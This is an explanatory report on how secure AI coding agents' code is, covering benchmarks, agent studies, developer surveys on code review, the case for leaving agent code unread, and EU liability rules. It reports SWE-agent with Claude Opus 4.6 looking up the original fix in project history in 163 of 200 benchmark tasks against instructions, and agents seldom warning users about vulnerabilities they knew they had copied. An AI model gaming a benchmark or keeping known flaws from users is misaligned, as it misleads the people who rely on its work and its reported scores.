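Santos de Moura and colleagues avoided the problem by running every program against an input designed to exploit it. They used CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that covers 31 types of weakness. As in Veracode's test, the model completes a function and the prompt contains no request for security. The researchers took 100 samples per task from each of 32 models, for a total of 380,800 programs.

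The main measure is the gap between how often a model's first attempt works and how often it both works and resists the attack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced working code in 94 percent of attempts and code that was also secure in about 66 percent, a gap of 28 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest gap among the newest flagship models, at 13 points. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in 2024, had a gap of about 30 points.

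In these results, the newest flagship in all seven model families wrote more working, secure code than the first one tested, which contradicts the view that models had stopped improving. Every family still wrote some insecure code, however, and some of the newest models introduced a vulnerability that their predecessors had avoided. They treated a user's search text as a regular expression, a type of search pattern that can be written to keep a processor busy almost indefinitely, whereas the earlier models had used a safe plain text search.

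The two methods agree on log injection. Nearly every model in every family failed when Santos de Moura and colleagues ran the attack, so Veracode's scanner alone doesn't explain its low score. The insecure Python samples copied the user's message into the log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker add a false entry on a new line. Models differed more on cross-site scripting, though the average of 15 percent conceals this. OpenAI's flagship eliminated the flaw, while Qwen's models failed almost every time.

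A library's design sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. One group of tasks involved checking the signature on a login token. Working code was insecure in 73 percent of the Go samples and 71 percent of the C samples, but in only 4 percent of the Python ones. The Python library does not read a token unless the programmer names the permitted signing method, so nearly every sample named it. This requirement made insecure code hard for either a person or a model to write, much as Rust's compiler does.

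### Agents on whole tasks

Function-completion tests don't measure how a coding agent explores a project, edits several files, runs the program and corrects its own mistakes. Newer benchmarks therefore give agents a feature to build in a real code base. Most remove code that contained a known vulnerability and have the agent rewrite it from a description that doesn't mention security. Hidden tests check whether the feature works, and a recorded attack checks whether the vulnerability has returned.

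For each of 105 memory errors in C and C++ projects, Chen and colleagues located the change in which a person had first introduced the flaw. They then gave AI agents the same request and the same version of the code that the person had worked from. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8 percent of tasks. Its code was correct in 46.7 percent of tasks, so about half of the code that worked was also secure.

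In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. "Vibe coding" means telling an agent what a program should do and accepting the result without studying the code. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent of them.

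The security company Endor Labs has since run newer agents on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks, all from Python projects. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the most secure combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, produced working, secure code for 17.3 percent of the tasks. Of the Codex solutions that worked, about 72 percent were insecure. Compagna's conclusion that more than 80 percent of generated code contains vulnerabilities also counts code that didn't work as vulnerable.

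Security scores on this leaderboard then more than doubled in five months. In June, Compagna (2026) measured 19.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. Endor Labs reported 29 percent for the same model in a different agent, Cursor, so the choice of agent can matter as much as a new generation of models. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 37.4 percent. It produced working code on 87.2 percent of tasks, but over half of that code was still insecure. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) placed GPT-6 Astra just behind Claude Fable 5.1.

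The leaderboard also shows how easily such scores can be wrong. Each project came with its full history, which included the original fix. Compagna found that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the fix there in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Endor Labs began excluding such cases, and later also excluded solutions that a model had evidently memorised in training. It also corrected errors in its scoring after some new models had at first looked more secure than they were.

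The largest of these benchmarks, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026. It turned each of 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks: fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a large part of the project. Five of the six models produced working code in about 90 percent of the 450 tasks. The most secure model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure in 25.1 percent. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and ranked in the middle of the six.

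Because the three tasks share a vulnerability, the benchmark also shows whether function completion makes agents seem worse at security than they are. The effect appears small. Security stayed level or improved as the tasks grew, while the share of working code fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the old design, whereas an agent starting from scratch chooses its own checks. Even so, Fable 5 secured all three versions of a vulnerability only about 12 percent of the time.

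*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7 percent of attempts on the paper's 48 tasks. The table compares the agent results. Its last column covers only code that worked, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Test | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
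|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues, 105 tasks | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 186 tasks | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Compagna, 200 tasks, April 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Haynes, same tasks, September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Wu and colleagues, 450 tasks | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% | about 28% |
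| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, 48 tasks | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |

The models alone can't explain a jump from 28 to 92 percent between releases only months apart. A benchmark's score also depends heavily on how its test cases are chosen. Wu and colleagues ranked their public vulnerabilities by difficulty and selected the hardest. They favored large projects and flaws whose fixes had changed many files.

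### What agents leave out

In December 2025 the security start-up Tenzai had five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three web applications. The agents received identical prompts, which specified the features and technology but gave no security guidance. Tenzai searched the 15 applications with scanners and attacking agents, and people verified every finding. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reported 69 vulnerabilities, while a later talk abstract published by AppSec Day Israel (2026) gives 70. Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that no agent was clearly the safest.

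None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. For SQL, the agents consistently used the secure form shown above. For cross-site scripting, they often failed to clean up the user's input, but the standard web frameworks they used made it harmless when displaying it. This may explain part of Veracode's 15 percent, because a scanner that checks one function detects the missing clean-up but may not account for a framework that would prevent the attack in a finished application.

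The agents did worse where no standard fix existed. All five introduced a server-side request forgery vulnerability, which lets an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chooses, perhaps one inside the company's private network. Four of the five let a customer order a negative number of items. The applications also almost entirely lacked protections nobody had requested, such as a limit on login attempts.

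Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with many more tasks. The six models they tested wrote working, secure code in 34 percent of the attempts involving memory safety and 24 percent of those involving injection. The rate fell to 2 percent for server-side request forgery and below 1 percent for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. The need for a bounds check is clear from the code itself, and a careful programmer adds one out of habit, but whether a server may contact a given address depends on a policy that the task description never mentions.

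In one of their examples, the model Kimi K3 worked carefully but missed a security flaw. It had to rebuild a Java component that imports files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read eleven files for context, wrote 207 lines, and then wrote 27 checks, which it expanded to 33 after finding and fixing a bug with damaged archives. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of Java object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed every test.

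Agents can produce vulnerable code even when the task is explicitly about security. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems insecure Python code to repair or rewrite. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases in which the new code passed the available tests but was still vulnerable. In nearly half of them, the agent left out a necessary protection. In one case, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the call that let a user run commands on the machine. All the runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the 17 percent rate is a poor guide to current agents. However, Wu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in much newer agents.

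Different models tended to fail on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code for 25 percent of all the tasks set by Wu and colleagues, but for only 15 percent of those that Claude Fable 5 had failed. Using a second model therefore helps, but less than it would if the models failed independently.

### Old code as a template

Coding agents read the existing code in a project and tend to imitate it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured what happens when that code is insecure. They prepared 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent had to write the same missing code from the same description, at a place where a memory error was possible. The tasks differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary protection, such as a bounds check.

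Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability in 91 percent of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42 percent when it was insecure. All five models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the project compiled and the recorded attack failed. They did not fully test the feature, so the absolute rates may be too high. The difference between the secure and insecure versions is more reliable because nothing else changed.

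The effect was much weaker when the agent didn't need to read the insecure code. In another 96 tasks, agents built a new web service in a folder beside existing, unrelated ones. Insecure existing services lowered the share of new services that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

The agents could usually recognize the flaws they copied. Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review vulnerable code they had just written, and they identified the flaw in about 70 percent of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they usually cited the insecure example. But they seldom mentioned the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in about 12 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

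This finding complicates Google's case for leaving old C and C++ code alone while its vulnerabilities decline. If agents copy insecure patterns from that code into new features, the old code will keep leading to new flaws. Writing the new features in Rust would prevent the memory errors, but an agent could still leave out a permission check because the old code lacked one.

### Asking for secure code

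Most of these tests leave security out of the prompt because many users do the same. Some studies tried the obvious remedy of asking for secure code. Wu and colleagues retested four models after adding a sentence to every task asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Sun and colleagues added a reminder to follow good security practice, and *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* compared a prompt that asked only for working code with one that also asked for security.

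| Test | Model | Successful without the request | Successful with the request |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, insecure surroundings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, secure surroundings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.0% | 100% |
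| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.7% | 87.9% |

Adding one sentence about security to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the tests by Wu and colleagues, with almost no loss of function. So a good part of the failure rate in security-neutral tests reflects prompts that don't ask for secure code, and a company that always includes such a sentence should expect fewer vulnerabilities than the headline rates imply.

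But the gain isn't dependable. DeepSeek's model barely improved. Sonnet 5.5 wrote more code that resisted attack but less that worked, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. In the original SusVibes experiments, even hints about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem. The reminder also didn't help with server-side request forgery and information exposure, two of the agents' weakest areas, which stayed near the bottom in the tests by Wu and colleagues. A general request for security doesn't specify which data is confidential or which addresses are off limits.

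Besides a general instruction, Tenzai tried two more elaborate methods. In one, an agent added specific security requirements to the prompt before the work began. In the other, the coding agent reviewed its own finished application. According to AppSec Day Israel, the three methods fixed many but not all of the problems. Sun and colleagues also warn against the common instruction to follow a project's existing style, which made agents copy the project's insecure patterns more often.

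### From a test rate to shipped software

Rates of vulnerable code in tests are most useful for comparisons in which only one thing changes, such as the model, the prompt or the surrounding code. They also show that reviewers should pay more attention to permissions, confidential data and network requests in an agent's work than to SQL queries. These patterns recur across tests with different tasks and judges, so they don't depend on any one benchmark's design.

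The researchers chose tasks in which a vulnerability was possible, so their test rates don't show what share of shipped code is vulnerable. If, for example, one change in 50 in a real project offers such an opportunity, and an agent gets 60 percent of those wrong, then 1.2 percent of its changes introduce a flaw of this kind. The assumed share of one in 50 affects that result as much as the failure rate does, and the benchmarks don't measure it. No one can convert a failure rate per task into a vulnerability density like the one Google reported for Android, either.

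The tests can also miss vulnerabilities. A recorded attack checks for one known vulnerability, or a few variants of it, so code that passes may contain others. Chen and colleagues also scanned for new problems, but their tool was wrong about half the time. Memorization can also skew the results, because the models' training data includes public projects. Memorizing a fix makes a model look more secure than it is, while memorizing the original flaw may make it look less secure. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced old code along with its vulnerability.

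The main limitation of most of these benchmarks is that they can't show whether agents write vulnerable code more often than people do. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues built their tasks from places where a human programmer had written a vulnerability, so those programmers would score zero on security. An agent that avoids the flaw half the time has done better than they did on those tasks. An early study of Copilot by Asare and colleagues, summarised by Kadam, used the same kind of scenario. Copilot repeated the human's vulnerability more often than it produced the fix, but not every time. A fair comparison would also need tasks that people had handled safely, to show how often agents introduce flaws in those.

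The benchmarks measure flaws in code as the model wrote it. In a company, a scanner or reviewer may still catch a flaw before release, and a vulnerable function may be unreachable from outside. How many flaws remain in released software depends on those checks and on whether anyone still does them.

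## 2025 to 2026: developers stop reading the code

Even careless users of the early Copilot glanced at its suggestions, which were usually a few lines long and had to fit into code they were already writing. A coding agent returns a finished change that may be thousands of lines long, and the developer can try the program and accept the change without opening a file.

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this way of working "vibe coding". Kemper's *When the Vibes Are Off* (2025) quotes his invitation to "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy was writing about throwaway weekend projects, where a failure does little harm. In LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering, says that much of the extra code people now generate, such as one-off scripts and internal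 dashboards, is disposable software that nobody would have written before. He sees it as a harder question whether people are equally casual about systems that matter.

AI tools had reached those systems. In October 2025 the code-analysis company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people, nearly all of them software developers, who had used AI at work in the past year. In the resulting *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 58 percent said their teams used AI on business-critical or mission-critical services. A quarter used agents regularly, and another 39 percent had experimented with them.

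These figures don't show how much code went unread. Sonar's questionnaire also treated vibe coding and "creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code" as one activity, which 48 percent said their teams did. But a team can have an agent write a whole project and still read all of it. Programmers who have stopped writing code may also still read a great deal of it, so reports that they have stopped don't show how much goes unread either. In February 2026, for example, Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said the company's top developers had not written a line of code since December, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers.

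### Reading everything, some of it or none

Some teams still have a person read every line of a change before merging it. LeadDev found that 57 percent of organisations require full manual review of all AI-generated code, though reviewers may not always read it closely.

Other teams, including CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, read only samples or risky parts. "Most of our low-risk and low-impact changes ship without a human review," its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*. CodeRabbit counts the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill would always send certain changes, such as those to payments, authorisation rules and database structure, to an engineer who owns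 that area.

Teams that read nothing rely on tests, scanners, other agents or simply trying the program.

Selective reading is older than coding agents. The NIST guidelines of 2021 suggested manual review only for small, risky pieces of code. But people wrote the rest of the code then, so somebody had once thought about every line. When an agent writes the code and the team reviews only part of it, there may be lines that nobody has ever read. The team must also choose which part to review before anyone has read the code. It could skip a change that looks harmless, such as a new page listing a customer's orders, even though the agent left out a permission check.

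### What the surveys measured

Two surveys from November 2026 can be compared with Sonar's. CodeRabbit paid for LeadDev's survey, which questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. TestMu AI, which sells AI testing tools, published the other in *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). *81 Prozent liefern Code aus, den sie nicht verstehen*, an article in the German magazine *manage it*, gives more of the TestMu AI results.

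| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Sonar | They "completely agree" that they always check AI code before committing it | 48% |
| Sonar | They "somewhat agree" with the same statement | 27% |
| LeadDev survey | Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| LeadDev survey | Their organisation relies on agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
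| LeadDev survey | They are very confident they understand AI changes as thoroughly as human ones | 26% |
| TestMu AI survey | Their team has merged AI code or tests it did not fully understand | 81% |
| TestMu AI survey | Their team checks AI code automatically before merging it | 41% |

The 47 percent who let agents review their own code may still have people review it too. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent of respondents have both agents and people reviewing the same code. 74 percent said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which catches false alarms but not flaws the tool misses.

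Human review can also be shallow. In the LeadDev survey, 58 percent of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Sixty-eight percent said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, which is a serious problem for any team that chooses which changes to read.

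Sonar's wording makes its result hard to interpret. Somebody who "somewhat agrees" that they always check probably checks most of the time, so the result doesn't show that the other 52 percent let code through unexamined. "Check" may also mean running the program. Sonar's much-repeated finding that 96 percent of developers don't fully trust AI code has a similar weakness, because the 96 percent includes everyone who didn't completely agree that such code is functionally correct.

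TestMu AI's 81 percent includes any team that has merged code it did not fully understand, even once. Among developers the share was 93 percent. The German headline says that teams ship code they "don't understand", which is a stronger claim. Many teams could probably have said the same about code from a departed colleague. Justin Megawarne, a software consultant, told LeadDev that most people did not understand their code bases before AI either, and that AI has made an old problem grow faster.

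All three sponsors sell ways to check code, so they benefit from findings that people can't keep up. But respondents have a reason to overstate how much they review, since few professionals like to admit approving work they haven't read. These biases work in opposite directions, and the surveys can't show which is larger. Across the surveys, most developers say they still look at AI-generated code, and many say they don't fully understand what they approve.

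Much of the pressure on reviewers comes from the volume of code. Half of LeadDev's respondents said that each developer opened at least 25 percent more pull requests than before the team adopted AI tools, and 67 percent said pull requests had grown larger. If both their number and their size rise by 25 percent, reviewers face 56 percent more code. Gill says that, as a result, "people skim". Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites measurements that don't rely on self-reports. Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that they merged considerably more pull requests as their teams used more AI. Code churn, roughly how much recently written code developers change or delete, rose by 861 percent.

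Agent-written code can also take longer to read. In Sonar's survey, 38 percent of respondents said it took more effort to review than a colleague's code, while 27 percent said it took less. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, explains that people come to understand code as they write it, but must rebuild that understanding when they review code they are given. He calls the backlog of this work "verification debt".

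A confident explanation from a coding assistant can make matters worse. Kästner asked a class to fix a security vulnerability in an AI agent. The students' coding assistant proposed a two-step confirmation procedure that sounded robust but didn't work, and about 80 percent of the students lost marks because they believed it.

Some teams respond by holding code back. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026), 35 percent would not ship AI-generated code because they could not assess the risk.

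### Martin's case for reading nothing

On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin announced that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". The statement drew attention because Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book about making code readable. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes Martin's statement in full.

Martin's first reason was speed. If an agent writes 2,000 lines in an hour and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reviewing that work takes five hours. A developer who insists on reading everything therefore loses most of the speed the agent offers.

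His second reason was that he could gain confidence in the code without reading it. He placed "extreme constraints" on the agents, including unit tests of small parts of the program, tests written as structured everyday sentences, coverage targets and mutation testing. In mutation testing, a tool introduces small faults to check whether the tests detect them. Martin argued that code that met all these constraints deserved very high confidence.

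By October he had, in Seemann's words, "walked back on his harness use". The harness is the set of tests and constraints around the agents. This doesn't necessarily mean he went back to reading the code, but his confidence depended on the harness, so any doubt about it weakens the case for leaving the code unread.

Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, first reacted to unread code by asking how anyone could know it was correct, but he decided that this was a "knee-jerk reaction". Programmers misread their own code all the time, and code review misses defects even though research ranks it among the better ways to find them. Seemann sees software engineering as making falsifiable predictions about a program and checking them quickly. On that view, a passing test can justify trusting the code even if nobody has read it.

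Earlier in 2026 Seemann had been sceptical of using agents to check other agents, because something must then check the checkers. He now thinks that people were holding machines to a standard that people had never met themselves. In his view, an automated process only has to be better than the human one. He sees no inherent barrier to that, though he doesn't claim that it is better already.

Seemann recognises that missing tests are the weak point, and calls them the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks. Neither coverage nor mutation testing reliably finds these gaps, because both start from code that exists. If an agent never wrote a permission check, coverage has no line to measure and mutation testing has nothing to alter. The agents in the benchmarks described earlier often failed in this way. A human reader may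 overlook the omission too, but one who knows the system has a chance of noticing it.

Seemann's standard also requires a team to measure its results. In the LeadDev survey, only 22 percent of respondents said their organisations tracked the defects that reached production, and 24 percent said they tracked no review metrics. A company that doesn't know how many defects its human reviewers let through can't tell whether its agents do better.

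### Why a coding agent is not a compiler

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in December 2025, argues against comparing AI agents to compilers. Some developers see no reason to read an agent's code because hardly anyone reads the processor instructions that a compiler produces. A Trail of Bits engineer heard this repeatedly at an AI conference in New York. Developers there argued that programmers once resisted C because it gave them less control than writing processor instructions themselves, and that today's resistance will pass too.

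Unlike a compiler, which takes code in a language with defined rules, an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, which leave a lot out. "Fix the authentication bug" doesn't specify which login system the user means, what the correct behaviour would be or which security properties must survive the change. The agent has to guess, and its guess can be plausible but wrong.

A compiler must also preserve the program's meaning. It may rearrange the work, but if the resulting program doesn't behave as the language prescribes, the compiler has a bug. Experts can demonstrate the bug without knowing what the programmer intended, and fixing it once helps everyone who uses the compiler. There is no comparable rule for deciding whether an agent has turned an English sentence into the right program. This difference matters most, because the rule lets programmers trust a compiler's output without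 reading it.

Trail of Bits illustrates the point with a C function that adds one to a whole number. Three leading models of the time translated it into Python in the same way. In C, adding one to the largest number that fits is undefined behavior, while Python simply produces a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, but the example is weaker than it looks, because the Python version returns the same result as C for every input where C defines one. The translation goes wrong only if the rest of the program relied on what a particular compiler did with the largest number. Like the models, a human translator would have lacked that information about the programmer's intention.

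The third difference is repeatability. A compiler given the same input and settings normally produces the same program, whereas a model given the same request twice will probably write different code. Trail of Bits puts great weight on this, perhaps too much. Two C compilers can produce different instructions from the same program, which is fine as long as both preserve its meaning, and a model that repeated the same mistake every time would be no safer. Repeatability does help evidence accumulate, because millions of earlier uses of a compiler are evidence about its next use, while a test of one generated program is weak evidence about the next program the agent writes.

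Compiling code and using an agent also differ in what developers keep. Developers keep the source code they compile and can discard the output, because the compiler can rebuild it. When an agent writes the code, they keep that output and build the next change on it. The request that produced it may survive only in a chat log, which leaves the unread code as the main record of what the program does.

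Even a correct compiler can introduce a security flaw. Some encryption code must take the same time to run whatever its input, because attackers can learn secrets from small differences in timing. Most programming languages can't express that requirement, so a compiler may break it while following every rule of the language. Trail of Bits has extended a widely used compiler system to address this.

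The company's main practical example is a bug in Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied source code. When a user's copy crashed, Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly and submitted a rewrite with a detailed explanation. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's Mac treated as identical. The reviewer had written the original function himself and still found Claude's explanation plausible. Running the program and its tests exposed the failure, so the case supports Martin's faith in tests as much as it supports human review.

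### Who answers for code nobody read

LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48 percent of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14 percent named the person who approved it. Those answers concern responsibility inside a company, and a court may assign it differently. Seemann imagines a judge who can't send a language model to prison but can sentence whoever approved the release. He points to the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which individual developers may have to take the blame.

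Two European Union laws adopted in 2024 place responsibility mainly on the company. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to products with digital elements, including software. It defines the manufacturer as whoever develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that markets software under its own name is therefore still the manufacturer if an agent wrote all the code.

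The Act requires manufacturers to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security. It doesn't say that a person must read the code. Kemper, a lawyer, observes that rules on risk assessment don't forbid automation or require human thought either, and that the product's compliance is what counts.

These duties start in stages under the text adopted in 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other obligations, including those on design and testing, apply from 11 December 2027. So in December 2026 a manufacturer must report an attack on a flaw in unread code, but it doesn't yet face penalties under the Act for how it developed that code.

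The new Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation, counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data they use only for work. They must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

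Leaving code unread gives a company no defence under these rules. A company can normally escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this depends on what anyone could have known, whether or not the company checked. A flaw that a competent reader would have spotted is unlikely to qualify. The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it doesn't. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, which a company will struggle to rebut if it can't explain its own code.

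The United States had no equivalent general law on product cybersecurity when Kemper compared the two systems in September 2025. Claims depended on industry-specific rules, general liability law and contracts, in which software companies often limit their liability. Kemper also warns that an agent can write the risk assessment and technical documentation as easily as it writes the program. She uses the term "vibe compliance" for the result, in which the paperwork would look complete although no one had examined the product.

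Seemann expects people to "play the odds" anyway. He compares this to self-driving in Denmark, where the traffic authority provisionally approved Tesla's system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible for the car.

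## 2026: vulnerabilities in AI-written code in real projects

In 2026 several research groups counted the flaws in agent-written code that had entered real projects, where developers choose the tasks and reviewers sometimes step in. Their results differed widely, probably in large part because they compared different kinds of agent code with different kinds of human code. In one study, vibe-coded changes introduced 3.8 times as many flagged vulnerabilities per line as human changes. In another, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many. In a third, agents' pull requests contained security weaknesses less often than people's.

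### How researchers identify agent code

Most open-source projects keep their history in Git, a system that stores every saved change, or commit, with its author, date and a message. Many coding agents add a line to the message naming the agent as co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found traces of 29 tools in Git records. *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-generated C and C++ functions, treats automatic tags as strong evidence that AI wrote the code, and a developer's own note, such as "generated with ChatGPT", as weaker evidence.

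A tag shows that an agent took part in a commit, but *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that it does not prove a machine wrote the code in question. A missing tag is even less informative, since a developer can delete the tag or paste in code from a chat window. Commits also leave out mistakes that someone fixed before saving the change, as *Between the Commits* (2026) notes, so these studies measure only the mistakes that reached the projects.

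*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files that bore signs of AI authorship. The analysis found a detectable weakness in 12.1 percent of them. Without a rate for similar files written by people, nobody can tell whether that is high or low.

### Session logs: 3.8 times the human rate

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the tagging problem by using session logs. It draws on almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories whose developers had installed a tool from Entire.io. The tool records what a coding agent does and credits each committed line to the agent or to a person. The sessions date from January to September 2026, and about 69 percent used Claude Code.

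In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed lines. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding, but the label doesn't mean that nobody read the code. Users corrected the agent about as often in these sessions as in the others.

For each commit, the researchers ran the scanner Semgrep on the project before and after the change. They then counted the warnings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit changed.

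| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, at least 99 percent | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about one new warning per 2,100 lines, compared with about one per 8,300 in human-only commits. When people and agents wrote code together, new warnings exceeded removed ones by 0.07 per 1,000 lines, about the same as the 0.08 for people alone. Almost all of the excess over human-only code was in code that agents wrote with little or no human typing.

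A single Semgrep rule about GitHub Actions, the automatic jobs that build and test a project, produced 33 percent of all the new warnings. A job can borrow a step from another project by naming a version label, but that project's owner can later attach the label to different code. An attacker who took over the project could do the same and run malicious code in the builds of every project that uses the label. This is a real risk, but it is very different from a product letting strangers read its database.

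Very large human commits may also have exaggerated the ratio. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. Even allowing for rounding, this means vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6 percent of the added lines, so the other commits must have been much bigger. If people added copied libraries or generated files, which contain many lines and may trigger few warnings, the human rate would understate the rate for code that people typed.

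Baumann and colleagues give no margin of error for the 3.8 figure. The developers in their data are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

### Merged commits: 1.14 times the human rate

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) chose 182 open-source repositories with steady contributions from both agents and people. They examined commits merged from 1 May 2025 to 31 May 2026 and identified agents by author name, email address or co-author line. The average repository had about 170 commits with an agent's signature and 1,861 by people.

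Xia and Miller too ran Semgrep before and after each commit. They used OSV-Scanner to check whether a project's outside libraries had known vulnerabilities. They also tracked each added line to see whether a later commit changed it and, if so, classified that commit's purpose.

| Agent code compared with human code | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semgrep warnings per changed line of source code | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
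| Severe Semgrep warnings | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |
| Known vulnerabilities in libraries, per changed line that lists them | 1.10 | 1.06–1.15 |
| Severe vulnerabilities in libraries | 1.15 | 1.08–1.23 |
| Rate at which bug fixes later changed the lines | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Rate at which security fixes later changed the lines | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Rate at which the lines changed for any reason | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |

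A rate ratio is one rate divided by another. A ratio of 1.14 means that code written by agents has 114 warnings for every 100 in the same number of lines written by people. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of Semgrep warnings runs from 1.08 to 1.21. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh samples, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio. Because the whole interval is above 1, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the interval accounts only for chance, so even a narrow one can be wrong if the scanner or the labels are biased towards one side.

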